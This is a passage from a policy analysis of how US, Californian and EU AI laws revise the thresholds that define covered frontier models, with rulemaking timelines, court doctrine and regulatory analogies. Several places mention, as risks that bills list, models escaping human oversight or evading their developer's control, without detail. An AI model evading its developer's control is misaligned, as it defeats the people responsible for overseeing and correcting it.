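| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Commerce Department | At least every two years | Catastrophic risk, efficiency, costs, inflation, effect on firms | Up only | Yes |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Commerce Department office makes recommendations | At least every two years | Cyber and CBRN capability | Either | No |
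| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department proposes, Congress approves | Whenever the department proposes a change | Whatever can win approval in Congress | Either | Only after a joint resolution |
| H.R. 9477 (2026) | Commerce Department | One rule within 180 days, then no schedule | Risk to national security and public safety | Either | Yes |
| Senator Warner's July bill (2026) | New federal board, which reviews the tests only | "Periodically" | Serious risk to security, the economy or health | Either | No, the statute fixes the definition |
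| EU AI Act (2024) | European Commission | When necessary | State of the art, including efficiency gains | Either | Yes, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

### Binding rules and yearly advice in California

California's vetoed SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, both schedule the first revision for 1 January 2027 and further revisions every year. Under SB 1047, the state's Government Operations Agency would have issued regulations by that date to update the definition of a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect.

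The agency could have changed the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning. It would have had to consider how much compute developers had used for models likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal law, and the views of academics, industry and the open-source community. The bill addressed open release and weapons expertise through the board's membership, not as separate criteria for the agency to weigh. The board's nine seats included one each for the open-source community, industry, an expert in CBRN weapons and an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. People who understood the disagreements would have voted on them, but the results would have depended on who held the seats that year.

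If the agency missed its deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted. The state would still have had a definition, but a poor one could have stayed in place for a long time.

The agency could have raised or lowered the compute thresholds, but in practice it could only have narrowed the law. A model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change that figure, which was adjusted only for inflation. A training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $100 million, so a run of 10^25 would cost about $10 million and fall outside the law whatever compute threshold the agency set.

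SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to report to the legislature each year on whether and how to update three definitions. The updates are meant to ensure that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. The law sets no cost floor and gives no agency the power to change the definitions.

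The statute gives the department several considerations:

- It must take account of thresholds in international standards and federal law, and follow a federal definition as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53.
- It must take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
- It should prefer definitions that let a company find out whether the law covers it before it trains or releases a model.
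- It should prefer simple definitions, and ones that outsiders can verify.

The preferences for early notice, simplicity and outside checking all weigh against a capability test. A developer can't know the result before training, the test is complicated, and an outsider needs access to the model to repeat it. Compute does well on early notice and simplicity but badly on outside checking, since Epoch AI's estimates from public information can be wrong by a factor of two or more. Revenue probably does best on all three, although it is the weakest guide to what a model can do. A department that followed these preferences closely would write a definition that was easy to apply but missed a small team with a dangerous model.

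The phrase "well-resourced" could matter sooner. SB 53 now identifies large developers by revenue alone, which leaves out a laboratory with rich investors and no sales. Such a laboratory is well resourced, so the department has good grounds to recommend adding a test based on spending.

California bills usually pass by mid-September and take effect the following January. Even if legislators agreed with a recommendation delivered on 1 January 2027, it would therefore change the law on 1 January 2028 at the earliest, unless two-thirds of each chamber passed the change as an urgent measure. If algorithms improve as fast as Ball estimates, by then developers will need only a quarter or a fifth of the compute to achieve the same ability. The department could allow for this by recommending the threshold it expects to be right when the change takes effect.

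The argument for advice over binding rules is that elected legislators decide who bears the duties, while the yearly report keeps them from forgetting the subject. This arrangement is reasonable in a state that passes hundreds of bills a year, but it is much weaker in Congress, where none of Obernolte and Trahan's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would still have used it at the federal level. The bill's criterion, what models can do in cyber and CBRN fields, was the one most directly tied to the danger, but the office applying it could only recommend changes. If the office had found a small model with dangerous biological capabilities, it could have told Congress but would have had to wait for Congress to act.

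### What happens if legislators do nothing

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department propose a complete new definition rather than only give advice, but the definition would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so it is as hard to pass as an ordinary bill. The main advantage is that Congress would start from a finished text written by specialists.

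In the EU, the European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold, and the change becomes law unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a regulation that the statute authorises it to make. It consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comment. After the Commission adopts the act, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend this by another three.

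If legislators are too busy or divided to act, the American definition stays the same while the European one changes. Hawley and Blumenthal's version would protect developers from an official who wanted to cover many more of them, but it would also keep covering developers that an old threshold had begun to cover by accident. Kumar and Manning forecast that 45 to 148 models will have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and the department could not exempt the harmless ones unless Congress acted. Small firms would therefore have reason to dislike this clause, even though it looks like a restraint on regulators.

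The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) describes a programme that would track concerns about civil liberties and labour protections as well as national security. A definition suited to weapons risks might not suit the other concerns, since a model can affect many workers without being near the frontier. The department would need both chambers to approve any compromise.

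The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. But it sets no deadline, and as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. Growing training budgets are a reason to raise it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Without a deadline, even a regulator with full power to act can put off that choice for years.

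### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The thresholds could be raised but not lowered. The Under Secretary would have to decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the decision with reasons. An increase would require notice-and-comment rulemaking.

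Because the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold, it could miss dangerous models that are trained efficiently. Suppose the bill became law now, and some dangerous ability currently takes 10^26 operations to train. If developers need a quarter as much compute each year as the year before, the same ability would take about 6 × 10^24 by the time the first review was due. Even with test results proving that models at that level were dangerous, the Under Secretary could only leave the threshold at 10^26 or raise it. If the Under Secretary had raised it to 10^27 because most large models were harmless, the threshold would be about 160 times the compute that the dangerous ability required.

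It is also unclear whether the Under Secretary could undo a mistaken increase. The U.S. House of Representatives text lets the official "increase" the thresholds and does not mention reversing an increase. Agencies can usually repeal their own rules, so a court might allow a reversal, but a repeal could only bring the compute threshold back to 10^26. An official who thinks an increase may be permanent has a reason to delay it until the evidence is overwhelming, which would keep the law applying for longer to the harmless firms that the clause is meant to release.

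The answer to the worry is that coverage already grows without anyone lowering a threshold. Training budgets rise every year, so a fixed threshold covers more models and eventually smaller companies. Supporters of a one-way power can say that it corrects this drift, and that a power to lower thresholds would add to it. They can also argue that a cautious official may keep extending the law, because the public will blame a regulator for a disaster caused by an uncovered model but will hardly notice the start-ups that gave up because of paperwork. With a one-way clause, a company that stays below the threshold knows that only Congress can bring it in. Obernolte and his allies have promised a law for the largest developers, and the clause would help keep that promise after they leave office.

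The drift is real, and Kumar and Manning's figures support it. The evidence that officials will lower thresholds is much weaker. The European Commission has been able to raise or lower its threshold since 2024, and the pressure reported so far, from France, Germany and others, has been to raise it. Two years of evidence from one regulator doesn't prove much, but it suggests that lobbying by covered firms can influence officials at least as much as fear of blame does.

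A one-way rule also suits dollar thresholds better than the compute threshold. Inflation and growing budgets both push dollar amounts up, so there will seldom be a good reason to lower a revenue or spending threshold that was sensible to begin with. For the compute threshold, there is one strong pressure to raise it and another to lower it. Raising it also has larger consequences, because it determines whether a developer has any duties under the bill, while the dollar thresholds determine only how many duties the developer has. Congress could keep the one-way rule for dollar thresholds and drop it for compute without exposing start-ups to the heavier duties.

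If that still seemed too open-ended, Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold only after finding that a particular model below it had a dangerous capability, or could set a minimum, such as 10^25, below which the threshold could not go. It could also apply a lower threshold only to developers that already pass the spending test. That limit would cover a successor to OpenAI's o3-mini without affecting any small company, but it would also miss a small team that had distilled a strong model.

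Under the same clause, a new threshold can't take effect until 180 days after the final rule. This delay fits poorly with a power that can only release firms. Companies need notice when a law is about to cover them, but raising the threshold never covers anyone new. A developer that the Commerce Department had just found to be harmless would have to keep complying for another six months.

The bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider how a change would affect firms subject to sections 5 and 6. This requirement does not mention section 4, which sets out the reporting, framework and audit duties that would apply to smaller covered developers. The omission may be a numbering mistake, since the same clause refers to definitions by letter although the bill numbers them. As written, the clause does not clearly require the Under Secretary to consider the section 4 duties, which matter most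 to a developer that has just crossed the compute threshold.

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, but to review the thresholds that decide who needs a framework only every two years. The two reviews would draw on much of the same evidence about what models can do, so reviewing the thresholds every year as well should add less work than it seems.

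### Adding or releasing one model at a time

The EU AI Act also lets the Commission change coverage without setting a new threshold, by designating a single model as having systemic risk. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists what the Commission should consider: the model's size, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, how autonomously it can work, which tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it.

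A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons.

In Europe, the threshold of 10^25 operations mainly determines who has the burden of proof. The law presumes that a model above it has systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise, while the Commission must show that a model below it belongs with the largest ones. An outdated threshold is therefore less harmful than it would be in the United States, where SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act give officials no way to apply the rules to a model below the threshold.

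Designation is useful for models like Kimi K2.5, a strong open model that falls below the European threshold. The Commission could designate it on benchmark results without changing the threshold for other providers. The criterion about reach would be harder to apply. The Act presumes a high impact when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, but people who download open weights don't have to register. The Commission would have to rely on download counts, which include people who never run the model and miss copies passed between users.

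Designating a model takes longer than applying a threshold to it, and is harder for developers to predict. Officials have to notice the model, test it or find someone who has, hear the developer's side and write a decision that will stand up in court. That is practical for a few unusual models a year but not for the dozens that may pass 10^25, so the Commission still needs a sensible threshold for ordinary cases.

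H.R. 9477, the AI Incident Reporting Act in the U.S. House of Representatives, also provides for designation, but its text is ambiguous about how this would work. The Commerce Secretary must issue regulations that set thresholds and "designate" the developers and models that pass them. If the regulations can designate every model above a threshold automatically, a new model is covered as soon as it qualifies. If the Secretary has to name each one by regulation, every new model needs its own round of public comment, and many would be obsolete before that round ended. The first reading is much more workable, and lawmakers could ensure it applies by adding one sentence.

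H.R. 9477 requires the first regulations within 180 days but sets no date for a second set. The Secretary could revise them but would have no duty to. Even a duty might not be enough, since the Commerce Department never carried out the one in Executive Order 14110. The order still worked because it had an interim compute threshold, which H.R. 9477 lacks. If the Secretary missed the 180-day deadline, the bill would cover no models.

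Senator Warner's July bill requires providers to register their frontier models before releasing them. The U.S. Senate text provides for revision mostly through required procedures for a provider to contest the need to register and for officials to remove a model from the registry. The registry must open within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but the board that will work out which capabilities count does not have to first meet until day 120. Officials could therefore spend at least the first month deciding appeals about a definition that nobody had yet translated into tests.

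### A yearly rule with three considerations

Warner put forward another bill in September, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* lists his fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey as co-sponsors. Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, reports that the bill would set up an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share "any new models" with the government before releasing them. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would keep trying.

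Developers and hobbyists publish new models all the time, so a duty to share every one would overwhelm any board. Such a law needs a definition that selects the few models worth examining. The regulator could define covered providers by rule and update the rule every year, considering the burden on small businesses, the relevance of providers' systems to national security, and whether providers release model weights.

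None of the schemes in the table combines all of those features. SB 1047 had the binding yearly rule but not the list of criteria. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the full list, because the Under Secretary must consider the effect on some developers, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes CBRN and cyber weapons. But its review is every two years, and open release is not among the criteria for changing a threshold. SB 53 requires a yearly review that includes consultation with the open-source community, but the review produces only advice.

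A clause that only listed the three considerations would leave the regulator much to decide, including whether "small business" follows the Small Business Administration's ceilings or a test that also counts investors' money, and whether the burden includes harm to start-ups that build on a covered model. Congress could settle each of these questions in one sentence.

"Relevance to national security" could refer to a model's underlying ability or to what an ordinary customer can get from it with the safeguards on, and these differ for most closed models. The phrase also might not cover a model that evades its developer's control, unless the resulting harm is considered a national security matter. H.R. 9477 avoids that doubt by listing attempts to escape human oversight separately from cyber and CBRN capability.

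Weight release is the least defined of the three, because the clause doesn't specify whether it counts for or against covering a developer. One official could consider publication and cover a developer sooner, while the next could consider it and grant an exemption. A developer planning an open release two years ahead wouldn't know which to expect. If Congress added "because published weights cannot be recalled", or "so as to preserve access for researchers and small firms", the regulator and the courts would at least know what it intended.

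The clause would also need limits on what the regulator can change. A power to "define" covered providers is broader than a power to adjust a threshold, so the regulator could replace compute with a capability test when compute stopped being useful, as the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised. But it could also write a definition that covers thousands of companies or none. The FRONTIER Act limits the regulator by fixing the starting numbers and the direction of change. A looser limit would be to state who the law is for, as SB 53 does with "well-resourced frontier developers", and let the regulator choose the measure.

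"Update" is also ambiguous. It could mean writing a new definition each year or only reviewing the old one. Requiring a change every year would inconvenience developers, some of whom train a model for months and need to know at the start whether the law will cover it. It would be better to let the regulator confirm the existing definition, provided it publishes its reasons, as the FRONTIER Act requires.

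The first year needs its own rule, because if the statute contains no definition and the regulator is late, nobody has any duties. That gives companies that oppose the law a reason to slow the process down. SB 1047's approach solves this with almost no downside by writing a definition into the statute that stays in force until the regulator replaces it. A delay then leaves the old threshold in place, which is usually a smaller problem than having none.

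A yearly rule also has to deal with models already on the market. The FRONTIER Act applies a changed threshold only to obligations that arise after the change takes effect. In a two-way system, that would let a newly covered developer test its next model without also testing its old ones, which is fair when the old ones are harmless. Exempting the old models would be a mistake if the regulator had lowered the threshold because of one of them. The regulator could apply the new threshold to future releases and separately designate the existing model that caused the concern.

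## Can an agency rewrite the definition every year?

If a new definition takes effect every 1 January, the agency has twelve months to gather evidence, propose a rule, answer comments and publish the result. American agencies can do this in a year, but the typical major rule takes a little longer, and agencies often miss yearly deadlines that Congress has set.

### One cycle, month by month

The table shows a cycle that begins on 1 January. The figures for White House review and the final wait come from past practice and from statute. The others are assumptions about how quickly a well-run agency could work.

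| Step | Dates at a good pace | Days | Days at a slow pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | 1 January to 31 March | 90 | 90 |
| Draft the proposal | 1 to 30 April | 30 | 30 |
| White House review of the proposal | 1 May to 19 June | 50 | 90 |
| Public comments | 20 June to 18 August | 60 | 60 |
| Answer comments and write the final rule | 19 August to 17 September | 30 | 60 |
| White House review of the final rule | 18 September to 6 November | 50 | 90 |
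| Publish | 7 to 16 November | 10 | 10 |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 17 November to 16 December | 30 | 60 |
| Total | | 350 | 490 |

At the good pace the agency finishes with about two weeks to spare. At the slow pace it misses 1 January by four months.

In the first three months of the year, the agency would collect developers' figures for compute, revenue and spending, and get test results from a body such as CAISI. It would have to start building the tests before January, because one as hard as UK AISI's Zero Energy takes months.

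In April officials would write the proposed definition, their reasons for it and an analysis of its effect on small businesses. The draft would then go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews significant rules before an agency proposes them and again before it issues them. OIRA has 90 days for each review, and officials can extend that. Reviews took 50 days on average from 1994 to 2011, according to ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure.

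The public would see the proposal in late June. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs rulemaking, sets no minimum comment period, but 60 days is common. The agency must answer every significant comment, and developers' lawyers would send long ones. A rule normally can't take effect until 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is major, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). A rule is usually major if it affects the economy by at least $100 million a year. Few revisions would cost developers that much, but a rule can also be major because it harms competition or innovation.

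Companies can sue once the agency publishes the rule. The definition would still take effect on time unless a court suspended it, but the agency would be defending it in court while collecting evidence for the next year's definition.

Even if the agency published the definition on time, it would rest on old evidence. Officials would finish collecting the evidence in March, and the definition would apply until the end of the following year, when the evidence would be 21 months old. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they would by then be about 11 times as large as the ones the officials had studied.

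### How long American rules take

The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* examined 361 major rules that federal agencies issued from 2005 to 2014. The median rule took 401 days from first appearing on the government's list of planned rules to final publication, and 46% took less than a year. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) gives a much longer average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, and 3.8 years for those that agencies finished in early 2016.

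Much of the difference probably comes from one group using a median and the other a mean. A few very slow rules can raise the mean sharply, and six of the rules in Cato's sample took more than ten years. Cato wants fewer regulations and Public Citizen wants more, so each had a reason to prefer its own measure. For a yearly deadline, the most useful figure is the share of rules that agencies finish within a year. If an agency had a 46% chance of finishing on time each year, it would have a 2% chance of doing so five years in a row.

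The odds should be better than that, because an agency that revises the same rule every year can reuse its methods and its calendar. The Medicare agency resets payment rates for hospitals and doctors by rule every year and usually finishes on time. Its median major rule took just over a year, compared with two and a half years at the air pollution office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Medicare agency also has thousands of staff and decades of practice.

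The Commerce Department has neither for AI. It took nearly 11 months to propose its reporting rule under Executive Order 14110, and had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order four months later.

### What Congress could shorten

Congress created the notice-and-comment requirement by statute, so it can shorten or waive the process for a particular rule. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that Congress can also exempt the rule from White House review and set a deadline. Removing both White House reviews would save 100 days at the good pace, and cutting the comment period to 30 days would save another 30. The agency could then begin gathering evidence in May instead of January. But White House review lets other departments object. Without it, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would need another way to comment on a definition that depends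 partly on national security.

Agencies can already skip the proposal stage if they have "good cause", meaning that taking comments first would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. They seldom do so for major rules. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that agencies issued 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, 128 of them without a prior proposal. Of those 128, 55 responded to the COVID-19 pandemic. An agency would know that a revision was due every January, so it could hardly claim that it had no time to take comments first.

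The agency would have a stronger claim to good cause if a new model suddenly showed a dangerous ability mid-year. It could then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, and accept comments afterwards. The Commerce Department's export bureau did something similar in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China.

Another shortcut is a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone files an adverse comment. In the period GAO studied, the Energy Department issued 11 major rules this way under an energy efficiency statute and reported no adverse comments on any of them. A rule that brought new AI developers under safety duties would almost certainly draw an adverse comment, and the agency would have to withdraw the rule. The method might work in a year when the agency only adjusted dollar amounts for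 inflation.

### What a court would check

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion". In practice, the agency has to consider the relevant evidence, explain how it supports the decision, and respond to serious objections. A court can uphold the agency's number even if it would have chosen a different one.

In June 2025, a federal appeals court ruled partly against EPA because the agency had "disregarded the results of its own literature review without adequate explanation" when it assessed how a fuel rule would affect the climate. An AI regulator could lose for the same reason if it raised the compute threshold and ignored its own tests of models just above the old threshold. If the statute required it to consider small firms, national security and the release of model weights, it would have to discuss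 each factor every year, even if that factor had not changed.

The Constitution also limits how much Congress can leave to an agency. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935, and it has accepted a standard as loose as "generally fair and equitable". Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in a 2019 dissent that Congress should make all the policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. In June 2025, however, the Court kept the existing test when it upheld a telephone subsidy programme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

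Courts would therefore probably uphold a list of considerations for defining covered providers. But Congress has to give more guidance when it grants more power, so a list that gives enough guidance for deciding who files reports may give too little for deciding whose models the government can stop.

### Does *Loper Bright* forbid it?

The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, a forty-year-old doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently. Judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

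A statute can still let an agency define a term. The Supreme Court wrote in the same opinion that some statutes "expressly delegate" to an agency the power to define a particular term, and it did not disapprove of them. One of its examples is a law that requires companies to report any nuclear safety defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI statute could copy that wording almost exactly. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for people who draft AI laws, therefore goes too far when it tells lawmakers that they "can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies".

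The handbook is more accurate about statutes that use a term without directing anyone to define it. In 2010 the Energy Department defined "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small, and they lost because the court deferred to the department. The statute required the department to set efficiency standards for these motors but did not expressly direct it to define them. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the department would be less likely to win that case today. A law that put duties on "frontier developers" and only directed the Commerce Department to enforce them would have the same weakness.

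Even when a statute expressly lets an agency define a term, courts decide how far that power reaches. An agency told to define "AI providers" could not include electricity companies just because they supply data centres. Within those limits, judges review the agency's policy choices under the more forgiving arbitrary-and-capricious standard, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, warns that the cases the Supreme Court cited on delegation give less guidance than lawyers had hoped. The limits may therefore stay uncertain for some years.

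A statute that lets an agency change the numbers in the definition may also be too narrow to let it change what the definition measures. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over a question of great economic or political importance. Suppose an agency defined covered models by compute for ten years, then switched to a capability test because small models had become dangerous. Developers could argue that Congress never clearly authorised such a large change. Congress could reduce this risk by naming in the statute the measures the agency may use, including capability.

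### Fuel volumes, merger thresholds and bank size

EPA has long had to set the amount of renewable fuel, such as ethanol, that refiners and importers must account for each year. Defining covered AI providers is a similar task because officials must weigh several considerations, forecast a changing market and deal with well-funded industries that want different answers.

EPA has usually set the yearly fuel volumes late. It met the deadline for five of the 13 years from 2010 to 2022, according to the due dates and actual dates listed in the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2025). It settled the 2014 volumes in November 2015, almost a year after 2014 ended. GAO's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* describes how EPA set the volumes for 2021 and 2022 in July 2022 and revised volumes it had already set for 2020.

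Since 2023 EPA has had more freedom to choose the volumes, but it must set them at least 14 months before the year begins. The volumes for 2026 were due by 1 November 2024, according to the biofuel trade association Growth Energy (2024). EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) set them on 1 April 2026, a quarter of the way through the year. One complication was that EPA had granted a batch of exemptions to small refineries in August 2025. EPA issued a supplementary proposal on how to make up for the exempted fuel and took comments on it until the end of October.

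EPA did better at meeting its deadlines when it covered several years in one rule. Its July 2023 rule was late for 2023 and 2024 but about four months early for 2025. An AI agency could likewise publish thresholds for several years at once and change them only if new evidence made it necessary. Developers would have plenty of notice, although a three-year forecast of AI is much less reliable than one of ethanol production.

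Lawsuits have been slower still. AFPM's *Petition for Review* (2026), from a refiners' association, challenged the April rule within about two months, but a decision may take much longer. The June 2025 ruling against EPA's volumes for 2023 to 2025 came when only six months of that period remained, and the court left the volumes in force while EPA reconsidered them. In an earlier case, a court threw out the total for 2016, and EPA partly made up for it with extra volumes in 2022 and 2023. Refiners can correct an old mistake by blending more fuel later, but an AI developer can't go back and test a model before its release.

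Decisions on individual exemptions have also been late. EPA has 90 days to decide a small refinery's request for one. GAO found that in five of the nine years it studied, EPA took more than 200 days to decide more than half of the requests, which made it harder for companies to plan investments. A law that let small AI developers apply individually for exemptions could easily cause similar delays.

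Merger thresholds have a much better record of annual revision. Companies must notify the government before a merger above a certain value, which Congress set at $50 million in 2000. The Federal Trade Commission has adjusted the figure every year since 2005 in line with gross national product. It rose from $119.5 million in 2024 to $126.4 million in 2025. In 2021 it fell from $94 million to $92 million because the economy had shrunk. The new figure normally takes effect in February or March, though a government shutdown delayed it to April in 2019. The commission doesn't need to take comments because the formula determines the figure.

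Bank regulation shows what happens when nobody is responsible for adjusting a threshold. In 2010 Congress applied stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets and did not index the figure. Even Barney Frank, who helped write the law, came to think it was too low. Congress waited until May 2018 to raise it to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that looser rules and weaker supervision after the 2018 law contributed to the failure, as did the managers' poor handling of interest-rate risk.

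Yearly revisions are therefore most reliable when officials only have to apply a formula. An AI law could use a formula to update dollar amounts, and could do the same for compute with a relative threshold like the one Kumar and Manning studied, so officials would not need a new debate each year.

A formula works only as long as its measure remains useful. In the 1990s the United States restricted supercomputer exports according to how many millions of theoretical operations a machine could perform each second. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years. Officials using a formula would still need to review the choice of measure from time to time, and that would take as long as any other contested rulemaking.

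### What frequent change costs

Developers could plan a training run under one definition and release the model under another. Suppose developers start training runs evenly through the year and release each model nine months after its run starts. If the agency revised the definition every 1 January, three-quarters of models would be released under a different definition from the one in force when training began. If it revised the definition every two years, the share would be three-eighths.

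The change would not affect most of these developers, because their models would be well above or well below the threshold both before and after it. The others would have some warning, since the agency in the timetable publishes its proposal six months before the new definition takes effect. The remaining unfairness is easy to fix for duties that apply during training, such as securing the weights. A developer could follow the definition in force when training began, while its duties at release would depend on the new one. Applying the old definition at release as well would be riskier, because the agency may have changed the definition to cover exactly that kind of model.

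A yearly rule would also let lobbyists press for changes every year. Large developers can pay lawyers to comment on every proposal, while a university laboratory or a ten-person company may manage to comment only once. Over several rounds, the agency would hear far more from the large developers. The fuel programme also shows that disputes can continue after a number is settled. Refiners and biofuel producers still fight over exemptions for small refineries, and in May 2026 the House passed a bill to rewrite those exemptions. A formula gives lobbyists less to argue about each year, but they will try harder to influence it when Congress writes it.

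Staffing is the more serious problem. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the agency pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. The bill introduced in July provides no such funding or hiring power, and only a very limited power to charge fees. It creates the new Under Secretary's post in one line of its definitions section.

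The Under Secretary would also have only 180 days to write several other sets of rules, including those on safety frameworks and on licensing outside verifiers. A small office would probably put these deadlines ahead of reviewing the thresholds. CAISI, which might otherwise help, lost two senior people, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, around the time the bill appeared.

The definition alone would require a modest budget. Twenty specialists at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, excluding tests. Recruiting them would be harder than funding their positions, because AI companies want the same people and can pay much more. Software could help with routine work such as sorting comments, but officials would still have to make the decisions and defend them in court.

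### How much power should the agency have?

The harm a mistaken definition does to a developer depends on the agency's powers over covered providers. A developer covered by mistake loses some time and money if the agency can only ask for reports, but could lose a product if the agency can block a release.

In September, Senator Cruz blocked Senator Warner's bill, which would have made developers share new models with the government before release. But he spent that same month negotiating the duty-of-care bill with Senator Klobuchar, so he was not opposed to all government power over AI. Other Republicans have been warier. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Representative Roger Williams of Texas warned against "too much government drama" and wanted to let companies compete first.

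The Cato Institute makes the fuller case against this kind of power in an October article about an AI plan by Senator Maria Cantwell (D-Washington). It argues that requiring audits before release could turn into government vetting of every new model, which officials could abuse, and that detailed mandates would hurt small companies most. It prefers the voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology writes with industry and updates continually. Such guidance avoids most of the delays in the yearly timetable because nobody has to comply with it.

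Warner replied to the more cautious approach in the Reuters interview, before Cruz blocked Warner's bill. He said much of the Cruz and Klobuchar bill dealt with reporting incidents after they happened, and that Congress "can't wait to have an incident". He has a point about open-weight models and autonomous attacks, where a report may come too late to prevent harm. His argument supports examining the most dangerous models before release.

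On 16 September, 20 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, sent the Senate a letter asking for more than Warner's bill. They want the government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" for advanced AI. They say companies have not been open about models escaping control before release, and that voluntary promises cover only what companies allow. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

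The best reply to the letter is that a binding standard has to go through the same slow process as a binding definition, so the government could end up enforcing last year's safety methods. The agency could avoid some of this by setting the result that developers must achieve, such as keeping attackers from stealing the weights, and letting them choose the method. The Cato Institute's worry about abuse is also reasonable, but the export-control order against Anthropic in June shows that the government can stop models without a new law. A statute with a public definition and court review would have given Anthropic more protection than it had.

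Anthropic's draft bill takes a middle position. CNA reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, but could not halt it alone. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or with losses above $1 billion, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model directly.

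Requiring a judge's approval would slow the agency in an emergency, though courts can issue temporary orders within hours. It would also make it safer to let the agency rewrite the definition every year. A developer that the agency covered by mistake might have to pay for an unnecessary audit, but it would not lose its product unless the agency convinced a judge that the model was dangerous.

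## Who is covered when the three considerations conflict?

A regulator that can write the definition still has to decide which providers it covers. National security, open release and the burden on small firms can support different answers for the same provider, as five invented examples show.

- The big laboratory earns $20 billion a year and keeps its weights closed. It trained its latest model with 10^27 operations and has spent more than $10 billion on AI in three years.
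- The funded start-up has no revenue and has spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money on research in the past year. It trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offers it free as a preview.
- The open-weight firm has 150 employees. It publishes the weights of a language model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.
- The university group publishes the weights of a model trained on DNA with 2 × 10^24 operations. Nobody has tested whether it could help design a dangerous virus.
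- The fine-tuning firm has ten employees. It downloaded an open-weight model that another company had trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, spent a day training it to handle insurance claims, and sells the result.

All five offer their models in California and the EU. The big laboratory's model, the start-up's model and the one the fine-tuning firm downloaded are also good at hacking.

### Five definitions applied

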